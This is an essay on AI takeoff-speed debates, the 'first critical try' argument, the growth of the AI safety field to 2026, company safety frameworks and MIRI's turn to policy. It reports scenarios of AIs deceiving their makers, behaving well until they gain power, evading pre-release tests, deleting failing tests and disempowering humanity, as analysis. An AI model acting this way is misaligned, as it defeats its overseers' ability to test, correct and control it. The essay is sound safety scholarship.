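Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could take such a measurement in AI. "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" he asked. Christiano suggested tracking, year by year, how much computing a fixed task needs or how good the results are for a fixed budget. Christiano had the stronger argument here, but his forecast depends on people using weaker AIs. He said a sudden takeoff was very likely if people kept AI out of AI research for some time and then changed their minds.

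Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, but gave a fast one about one chance in three, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Yudkowsky allowed that somebody might make money from a weaker AI for six months first, but thought everyone would still die.

Christiano and Yudkowsky went on looking for evidence. In another exchange later that autumn, Yudkowsky mentioned "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's side. Two weeks later he thought EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, might refute Christiano's view of the AI of the day.

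Later forecasts made the word "slow" harder to defend. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also by Alexander, describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Alexander compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, since a continuous change can still be fast.

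The dispute affected what people thought companies should do. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents an argument, attributed to OpenAI's leaders, for reaching AGI soon by gradual steps. On this view, a company that builds powerful AI early may make the takeoff safer. But if the takeoff will be fast whatever companies do, building early only leaves less time to prepare.

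### What AlphaGo Zero showed

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing against itself. It ran on four of Google's specialized chips and became superhuman after three days. This gave Yudkowsky and Hanson, who had debated each other in 2008, a real case to argue over. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side.

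Hanson had thought that an AI's ability would come mostly from accumulated knowledge and from parts supplied by many firms. AlphaGo Zero played better than its predecessor without using centuries of human knowledge of Go. It was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, and none of them had improved its own design. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against such fast progress, and he took this to mean that reality was more extreme than his own position.

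Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another good tool. Computer scientists already had simple tools that beat people at narrow jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and these had not produced general intelligence. He argued that most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, so one new tool would not let its inventors outdo the rest of the world. Hanson had estimated that at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries.

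A reader who leaned towards Hanson said one thing that would change his mind was a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated. Large language models have since provided much of that record. Each is a single neural network that learns mainly from text, and larger versions of similar designs have become better at writing, programming and mathematics together. Yudkowsky was right that a simple general method could replace a great deal of specialized knowledge.

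His argument also required one laboratory to pull far ahead and stay there, and Go counts against this. He had written that nobody else could simply build AlphaGo Zero, because they lacked either Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. In May 2018, about seven months after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Facebook released a similar program, which had beaten top professionals, along with its code.

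In 2021, Christiano suggested that Go programs had improved so fast because DeepMind put a large team on a problem that single programmers had worked on before. He did not expect the same with AGI, because by then companies would already be spending as much as they usefully could.

### Failure without a first superhuman AI

A slow takeoff could still end in disaster. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a disaster that no single AI causes. Its first part is based on the fact that trial and error works only for goals people can measure. It is much easier to train a machine to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and to persuade someone of a claim than to help them find out whether it is true. In this scenario, as AI gets better at hitting measurable targets, police forces suppress complaints and companies manipulate their customers. People do get richer for a while,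 countries that slow down fall behind, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

In the second part, some AIs seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that wants influence would try to perform well. Tests for good behaviour would reward the AIs that are best at seeming good. Such systems would mostly behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Then a war or a cyberattack might set off a chain of failures, or an automated army might ignore a general's order. Christiano added that if takeoff were fast enough, he expected something closer to the older picture, with the same basic problems arising inside one laboratory.

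Andrew Critch, a researcher at Russell's centre in Berkeley, cared more about the pressures on AIs than about the AIs themselves. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of a "production web". Companies buy software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too quickly for banks and regulators to follow. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that they do harm. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on these companies too much to stop them, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

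Critch then retold the story with details changed. The software replaces engineers before managers, or the banks automate themselves and keep up, but the story ends the same way because the companies still have to compete. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and that person comes back. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one person. Similarly, aligning one AI or shutting down one company might not change where the economy is heading. Critch thought people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete, whether the takeoff was slow or fast.

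When Critch urged people to pay more attention to politics and cooperation, Mitchell Porter, a regular commenter on LessWrong, defended the older view. Porter conceded that MIRI's aim of preparing for the first comprehensively superhuman AI had become unusual in a field that mostly dealt with more specialized systems. But he thought several projects were approaching the superhuman threshold with nobody in control of the process. In his view, politics and culture might moderate the risks, but the outcome still depended on whether the first project to cross that threshold was "safe" or "aligned" or "friendly".

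Porter is right if the first superhuman AI can end the competition, either by protecting humanity from rival AIs or by destroying humanity. If it can't, its owners will face the same pressure as the companies in Critch's story, and will have to let it do whatever keeps them in business. Critch's argument matters even if Porter is right, because competition affects who builds the first superhuman AI and how careful they can be.

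### The first critical try

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He thought most of the danger came from having to get alignment right on what he called the "first critical try". The argument runs as follows:

1. While an AI is too weak to defeat humanity, people can watch it fail and correct it.
2. Sooner or later, people will run an AI strong enough that one bad failure kills everyone.
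3. Nobody can test a safety method on an AI of that strength before relying on it.
4. So the method has to carry over, at the first attempt, from conditions where failure is survivable to conditions where it isn't.

An AI strong enough to win also has options that no weaker AI had, and it may know this. Yudkowsky guessed that about half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear after AIs had begun to deceive their makers. People could try to produce these problems earlier in a laboratory, but they would have to guess correctly what the problems would be.

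Yudkowsky expected that people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. He thought that with a textbook from a century in the future, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months, because the methods that work in practice might be quite simple. But he did not think they would have a century, because he expected five other projects to become able to destroy the world within two years of the leading one.

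The argument requires only that AI at some point becomes able to win, and that this changes something important. It does not require a fast takeoff or a single winner, so many of the objections to the first-mover effect do not apply to it.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted much of Yudkowsky's argument. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that catastrophically risky systems might come soon, without a clear warning that everyone recognized. He also accepted that people have to succeed on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that earlier experiments can teach them nothing about how to succeed, which Christiano rejected.

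### Would years of nearly human AI help?

In 2025 MIRI published a new introduction to the danger of superhuman AI, in which it wrote that AIs had spent little or no time at the level of top professionals in games such as Go before far surpassing them. Commenters objected that AI had not progressed this way in chess, mathematics, essay writing or programming. One of MIRI's defenders agreed that the wording was exaggerated and proposed a milder claim, that within a few years of machines becoming any good at a task, people usually can no longer compete with them. Another reader cited past cases in which AI had usually crossed the range of human ability within ten years.

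A critic answered that the milder version changes the argument. If nearly human AIs exist for several years, everyone will know about them, researchers can study how they misbehave, and companies can use them for safety work. The critic thought three years with such AIs would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

MIRI's side replied that nobody can forecast such a period well, so steering towards a pause is more sensible than planning to make use of it. They added that AI will probably speed up work on AI capabilities at least as much as work on safety. Such a period might also be hard to sustain. A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that AI might improve gradually and predictably and then jump to superintelligence. The hard part would be stopping at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than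 people.

Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress does not remove the first critical try. Suppose a city is raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. Even if the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of a day, or there are a hundred dragons with a hundred owners, the city still has to learn from small dragons how a large one will behave, and be right the first time.

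The critic agreed that conditions would change but asked why the lessons should fail to carry over, since a machine that works in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky answered with invented numbers. If 24 things change when AI becomes able to win, and people notice early signs of 12 and imagine another 6 in advance, the remaining 6 may surprise them.

These numbers don't resolve the dispute, because surprises are not always fatal. If each of the 6 surprises has a 2% chance of ruining the safety method, the method survives them all 89% of the time (0.98⁶). If each has a 20% chance, it survives 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Yudkowsky gave no reason to prefer one figure to the other. The best reason to assume a high chance came from the critic, who said it would be foolish to trust AIs with power just because they had behaved well without it. Unlike a machine shipped to Australia, an AI might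 deliberately behave well until it has the power to do otherwise.

Yudkowsky then pointed out that existing methods were already failing. AI models were deleting tests their code failed, and nobody had halted development to wait for better methods. The critic said this was a different claim. They had been discussing whether gradual progress would leave people with a fair chance if they used the time well, and Yudkowsky was now saying that people would not use it well. Both claims matter, but evidence that companies are careless supports only the second. It also supports Critch, who had blamed competition for much the same behaviour.

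### What had happened by December 2026

The best test so far of the 2021 dialogue between Yudkowsky and Christiano is Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which had just come out when they discussed it. Yudkowsky thought it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was almost useless and expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programming before anything dramatic happened.

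METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) found public models with horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, on tasks that were mostly software. Christiano was right that useful programming AIs would come years before any AI that could take over the world. But he expected AI's impact to double in about a year when it matched people. Impact is not the same as time horizon, but programmers have had much less time to get used to each new level than the word "slow" suggests.

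Christiano also predicted enormous investment before a takeoff. He imagined Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, huge growth in chip production, and annual research budgets in the trillions. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, mostly on chips and data centres. This falls short of Christiano's full prediction, but is much closer to it than to a world in which a research prototype takes everyone by surprise.

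The four-year test has no result yet, because world output is growing far too slowly to double in four years, let alone in one. If a superhuman AI took over next year, Yudkowsky would have been right about growth.

Open models give some idea of how quickly others can catch up. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", calculated from benchmark scores that the best model anyone could download was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. This was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. With a three-month lead and METR's doubling time, the lead formula gives

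2^(3 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.8.

The leader's time horizon would be about 1.8 times the follower's. For the best American open model, which was about six months behind, the ratio is 3.2.

Neither the lead nor the doubling time measures strategic power. A model that can do programming tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at winning a conflict, and might be no better at deceiving its operators. The horizon is also based on tasks the model completes only half the time, and a plan that needed ten such tasks in a row to succeed would work about once in a thousand attempts. An attack that needs secrecy has to be far more reliable than that. But a small advantage in ability could be decisive if it took an AI from hiding most of its actions to hiding all of them.

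The three-month figure also leaves out the stronger models that leading companies have not released, so the best AI in the world may be further ahead than the best one on sale. The first-mover effect depends most on the gap between the leading company and its nearest rival, which Raschka did not calculate. Anyone who downloads a model also needs chips to run it, and a company with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies.

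The ratio would also grow much faster if the leader's progress sped up before its rivals' did, and AI already does some of the work that could cause such a speedup. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. Its first report on time horizons, in March 2025, estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and progress has sped up since. A feedback loop would produce this acceleration, but so would more money and more chips. Nobody has yet shown how much slower the field would be without AI's help, so it is unclear whether AI has doubled the speed of its own improvement, as Christiano expected it to at some point.

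Some of the earlier claims on both sides have turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky expected ordinary AI to give little sign of what was coming before the threshold, but it has improved steadily in public for years. He also thought a small group with the right insight could leave everyone else behind. So far, the important methods have spread within months, and the leading companies have needed vast amounts of hardware as well as insight. In 2013, either development would have counted as evidence for Hanson. But Hanson was wrong to expect broad ability to need many separately built parts, and his suggestion that human-level AI might take centuries now looks like a large overestimate.

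The claims about what happens at the threshold remain untested, because no AI has yet improved itself without depending on human researchers, chip factories and budgets. Growth might become sudden once AI does nearly all of the research, or chip shortages and slow experiments might hold it back. It is also unclear whether a company that reached this point three months early could stop the others. People can look for evidence on both questions as AI takes over more of the work. But they can't fully test a safety method before the first critical try, because that would mean running it on an AI that could defeat humanity.

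## AI safety as an academic and company field, 2022–2026

In 2019, the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted nine papers on AI safety between them. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%, with the largest jump between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous. These figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post that used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract. The post counted work on advanced or misaligned AI as safety, and put fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in other categories.

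The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a much wider definition. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* counts any research focused on making AI systems perform their tasks in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including work on biased data, noisy images and explaining a program's decisions. The definition excludes research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might not count, although many of the papers it inspired would.

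ETO's *AI safety* defines the field so broadly that Bosch, which makes car parts, ranks eighth among companies in its tables for 2019 to 2024, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. Authors in the United States contributed to 11,829 articles and authors in China to 6,772, but China's yearly output grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for the United States. Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua University each produced more articles than any company. The tables leave out work published only in Chinese, so they probably understate China's share.

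The size of the field therefore depends on what counts as AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the obvious definition, research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how many safety researchers and organizations talk about their subject.

### People and money

The field looks much smaller when measured by full-time workers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other nontechnical work. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The analysis lists organizations known for safety research, so it leaves out most of the academics in ETO's count.

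The technical list includes roughly 260 people at nonprofits, 160 at companies, 130 at universities and 50 in government bodies, with nearly all of the government group at Britain's AI Security Institute. MIRI's ten-person technical group closed in 2024, and MIRI entered the nontechnical list that year as an advocacy organization with five people.

These numbers are what the post calls an intuitive guess, based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. Readers thought the figures of 30 people for Google DeepMind and 40 for Anthropic were too low. One noticed that each update had also raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested the current total might be 50–100% too low. Even twice as many people would be a small workforce for the problem MIRI had described, but it would be hundreds of times larger than MIRI's research staff of three in 2015.

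Much of the charitable money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that the organization has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, an online magazine about AI. At the three conferences, 120 safety papers acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy, while ten credited the next most frequently named philanthropic fund. Companies rarely say what they spend on safety research, so nobody can give a reliable total.

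### What researchers work on

The conference count sorts its 2,328 safety papers from all years into 17 topics, some of which the table combines.

| Topic | Papers | What the work involves |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Finding out what happens inside a neural network |
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming | 584 | Looking for inputs that make a model misbehave, and defending against them |
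| Alignment training | 457 | Training a model to behave as people intend |
| Safeguards | 199 | Stopping a model from helping with harmful requests |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Helping people judge work that is too long or difficult for them to check |
| Dangerous-capability tests and monitoring | 108 | Measuring what a model could do, and watching what it does |
| Scheming, control and model organisms | 48 | Studying AIs that deceive their makers, and limiting the harm they could do |
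| Agent foundations | 27 | Building a mathematical theory of agents, as MIRI tried to do |
| Other | 84 | Interactions between AIs, policy, forecasting, biological risks and AI welfare |

Only 239 papers are directly about superhuman AI, which is about 10% of the safety papers and 0.4% of everything the conferences accepted. They cover scalable oversight, scheming, control, agent foundations and model organisms, which are AIs that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Adding interpretability, which Amodei saw as the linchpin of his 2013 debate with Yudkowsky, raises the share of safety papers to 38%. That is too high, because some interpretability papers, such as one explaining how a language model does arithmetic, would be worth writing even if nobody ever built a superhuman AI.

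The 10% figure may be too low for the field as a whole, because many people who study superhuman AI don't send their work to conferences. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the experimental research on AIs escaping human control as small, fast-moving and published mostly as preprints and reports.

AI companies have mostly published safety research on topics that also improve their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways to use human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety tests. Three were about whether AIs seek power, three were about how to make AIs honest, and one used a model organism. None was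 about controlling an AI that its maker does not trust.

Delaney and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to companies' incentives. Safety research can protect a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its AI more useful. For example, training on human preferences, which taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in 2017, also makes chatbots helpful and keeps them from insulting customers. A company would pay for that even if it weren't worried about superintelligence. It gains less from showing that its own kind of AI can learn to deceive people, and Delaney and colleagues expected such research to progress slowly without outside funding. Their count doesn't include research that companies left unpublished.

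Some harms from ordinary products get little attention too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the academic papers it reviewed dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. Commercial incentives therefore favour problems that a company can work on before release, by improving the model, rather than simply moving researchers from distant dangers to present ones.

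### The case for a broader field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that people should stop treating existential risk as the centre of AI safety. They based this on a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research. They searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and finished the search on 1 November 2023. They narrowed the results to 2,666 papers using terms for the stages of a system's life, from design to removal. Tracing citations from 11 influential papers added another 117.

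They then screened the papers by title and abstract, and read the remaining ones in full. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety reason for the work, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383, which they sorted into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a neural network reaches its decisions, and the third with systems whose designers had misunderstood the requirements.

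The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", covered much of what MIRI had worried about. Its papers discussed agents that rewrite themselves, seize control of their own reward or resist correction, and a few discussed human extinction directly.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that emphasizing extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons and lead the public to think that safety is only about extreme scenarios. People who don't believe in those scenarios may also resist safety measures that they would otherwise accept. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would rather see AI safety as the latest branch of safety engineering, after aviation and medicine, but they still want research on existential risk to continue.

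The paper counts support this argument less than they seem to. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so searching for it finds a lot of work on noisy data. Most early writing about superhuman AI appeared in books, preprints and forum posts, which the search mostly left out, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. The review shows that many people do safety research for ordinary engineering reasons, but a count of papers can't show which danger deserves the most work.

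The comparison with aviation also assumes an answer to the main dispute. Aeroplanes became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers changed the next design. Yudkowsky argues that if the first critical try with AI went wrong, nobody would be left to investigate. The engineering approach is clearly right for accidents that people can survive, which include every AI accident so far. The three harms are real whether or not Yudkowsky is correct, and someone who fears extinction has as much reason as anyone to avoid driving away useful colleagues.

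Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* offers some evidence of such a division. It analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, comparing safety with AI ethics, which mostly studies present harms such as discrimination. By its measure, 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between them. But the study sorted papers by keywords, and about half the researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so the gap is less absolute than these figures suggest.

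AI safety and AI ethics also use different methods. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers. Ethics researchers often involve the people an AI system will affect, while safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, a method the ethics papers did not study. The safety papers' language has been moving closer to that of the ethics papers. The fields may be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may also be making the papers sound alike.

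### Forums, funders and fellowships

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied four activities of the community that had grown up around existential risk: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping movements have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. These movements include effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

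They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends the evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. The student's worry, career and reading all come from the community. Its members also bring its ideas into companies, universities and government.

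Money helped the community grow quickly. The researchers began their study with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says the community was not very big but very well funded when the study started in 2022. Volunteers did much of the work, and the community had its own charities, think tanks and polling organizations. AI safety researchers posted papers on forums without peer review, and others built on them at once because the problem seemed so urgent. The summary of a later podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describes the community as "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

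Fellowships are now one of the main ways into AI safety. The best known is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Transformer reports that its applications have risen about twentyfold in three years and that its acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. MATS led 48 of the safety papers at the three conferences, more than any other organization counted. Donors close to effective altruism provide much of its money.

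The community responded little to Ahmed and colleagues directly. When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the three comments were mostly about formatting, though one reader also said that the main point was hard to find. Critics made more use of the work. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on it, and also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, before the forums and their funders existed, that machines might come to dominate people.

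The way a belief spreads affects how much weight to give to agreement about it, but doesn't show whether it is true. If a hundred researchers came to fear AI through the same books, forums and fellowship, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of a hundred people who reached the conclusion separately. The same applies to academics who learned from their supervisors that the subject was silly. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. If early alignment researchers had waited for reviewers' approval, much of their work would probably never have appeared.

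A more specific criticism concerns experiments on scheming. Transformer describes a paper that compares these experiments with attempts about fifty years ago to teach language to apes, in which researchers saw more in the animals' behaviour than was there. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of people who already expect dangerous AI, so they may over-interpret what a model does. The critics take the risk seriously and want stricter experiments, which would also help these researchers recognise real scheming.

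Many AI safety researchers still publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, and still hire people they already know. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for not submitting papers to conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, or they were too busy. MIRI might have given the same reasons in 2018. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post from November 2025, argues that the community still admires "lone genius" research more than building organizations.

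But this community no longer produces most of the field's conference papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organization or funder that the conference count tracked. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The count misses some links, perhaps a tenth of those to organizations, but including them would not change the result much. Most of the growth since Ahmed and colleagues began their study has come from researchers whom the older network neither employs nor funds.

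### How companies came to set the agenda

Companies influence the field more by owning the systems that other people want to study than by writing papers. Universities write most of the papers. Of the 2,328 conference papers, Google DeepMind led 42 and had at least one author on 107, while OpenAI had authors on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

Access to the newest AI and higher pay both gave researchers reasons to leave universities for companies. Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model on a handful of GPUs. By 2025, according to Transformer, a leading model needed more than 100,000 GPUs, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, and a team of highly paid engineers. A typical doctoral student in computer science earned about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

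The access researchers need depends on the question they are studying. Anyone can type requests into a finished chatbot and record its answers. To see what happens inside it, researchers need the numbers that make up its network. To find out which part of its training made it deceptive, they have to retrain it with that part changed. Academics can do all of this with open models, although most can't afford to retrain a large one. But they need a company's permission to study a model before its release, when they could still warn the company about problems. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers think they have to be in industry for this reason, although some company employees say they have little more access than academics.

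Companies also control what their own researchers publish. DeepMind and OpenAI tightened this control from about 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering. Most of their comments concerned appearances, and researchers avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing. Another former OpenAI researcher said claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. Both spoke anonymously, and OpenAI's reviewers might describe the process differently.

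Some of this secrecy prevents harm, as MIRI hoped its own would, because a published defence can show an attacker how to get round it. But the decision about what to publish is now made by a company that loses money if the research makes its product look dangerous.

### A threshold for every model

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company safety frameworks, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Each framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research, and sets the level of each ability at which the company must add protections. The company tests its new models against these levels and decides whether it has done enough to release them. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger protections around its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological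 weapons.

The frameworks keep MIRI's idea that danger depends on crossing a threshold of ability, and that the developer has to prepare before crossing it. But instead of one threshold for the whole world, each company has several, and it checks its models against them again as the models improve. Most of the early thresholds concerned what people might do with an AI, while MIRI had worried about what the AI might do itself. A company can also learn from one release and improve its tests for the next, which MIRI didn't expect anyone to have time to do.

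The older concern, that people could lose control of AI, now appears in company commitments and in law. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind undertook to test for abilities that could "undermine human control". California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report loss-of-control incidents, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a risk to society as a whole. Yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* found no clear definition that everyone could use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control as AI operating outside human control with no clear way for people to regain it. This definition covers both Christiano's slow failures, in which people gradually hand over decisions, and Yudkowsky's sudden one, in which an AI fights its makers.

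Since 2002, Yudkowsky's rule had been to stop until he knew it was safe to go on. The frameworks mostly dropped this burden of proof, and a company following one usually proceeds unless its tests find a danger that its protections don't cover. This approach is workable, whereas Yudkowsky's rule might have stopped all development. But it also means that a danger nobody has thought to test for does not delay a release.

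How well the tests protect people also depends on whether they catch the most dangerous models or only those that hide their goals badly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of every 100 new models have seriously bad goals. If the tests catch 8 of them and pass all the good models, 2 of the 92 released models are bad, or about 2%. If models become better at hiding their goals and the tests catch only 2, then 8 of the 98 released models are bad, or about 8%. The company would see fewer models fail and might conclude that its training had improved. Testing each model before release could therefore favour AIs capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn, because it removes those that reveal their goals too early.

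Outside evaluators may notice things that a company misses or would rather not see, but they don't always recruit from outside the field. Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. METR has also hired from the charities that fund much of the field. People with these backgrounds are likely to understand the danger and know where to look, but they may overlook the same things the companies do.

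## From preparing for superhuman AI to trying to prevent it, 2021–2026

While companies were writing rules for building powerful AI safely, MIRI was coming to believe that nobody would manage to do so in time. Its main research project had failed by 2020, and it spent the next two years looking for another plan and explaining its views to other researchers. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he did not see "a way out through hard work alone". On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The pessimism was serious, although *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

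### Why MIRI turned to governments

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI now had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hope that governments would agree to stop AI development. MIRI still thought such an agreement very unlikely to save humanity, but it now thought an agreement more likely to do so than a technical solution, reversing its earlier view.

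MIRI had lost hope in the whole field, as well as in its own work. It thought most alignment researchers were studying problems unrelated to the main difficulty, or were assuming that difficulty away. It also thought there was little time left before AGI. In autumn 2023 it polled most of its researchers, and their median forecast put AGI nine years away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of them more than they expected, and suggested that AGI might need few or no new ideas.

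The public reaction was a more pleasant surprise. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. Harlan Stewart reported in MIRI's newsletter that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That winter Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their probability of an AI doomsday. Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) to the forum still described MIRI as an organization that studied the technical problems of making smarter-than-human AI safe, but within weeks MIRI had announced other priorities.

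The January strategy had three aims:

- Policy: to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, until people understand it far better and can keep it from careless or malicious users.
- Communications: to explain the danger to a wide audience, mainly in support of the policy aim.
- Research: to continue some work on alignment, and to add research that would help with the other two aims.

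If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down one project or the whole field if they later decided to.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better at research than at public campaigning, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and company leaders would achieve more over the next few years than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a wrong idea about space and time, until Einstein dropped that idea and made rapid progress. Failures by so few people are weak evidence about whether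 the problem can be solved, but they are better evidence about whether anyone will solve it within nine years, which was what MIRI had to judge.

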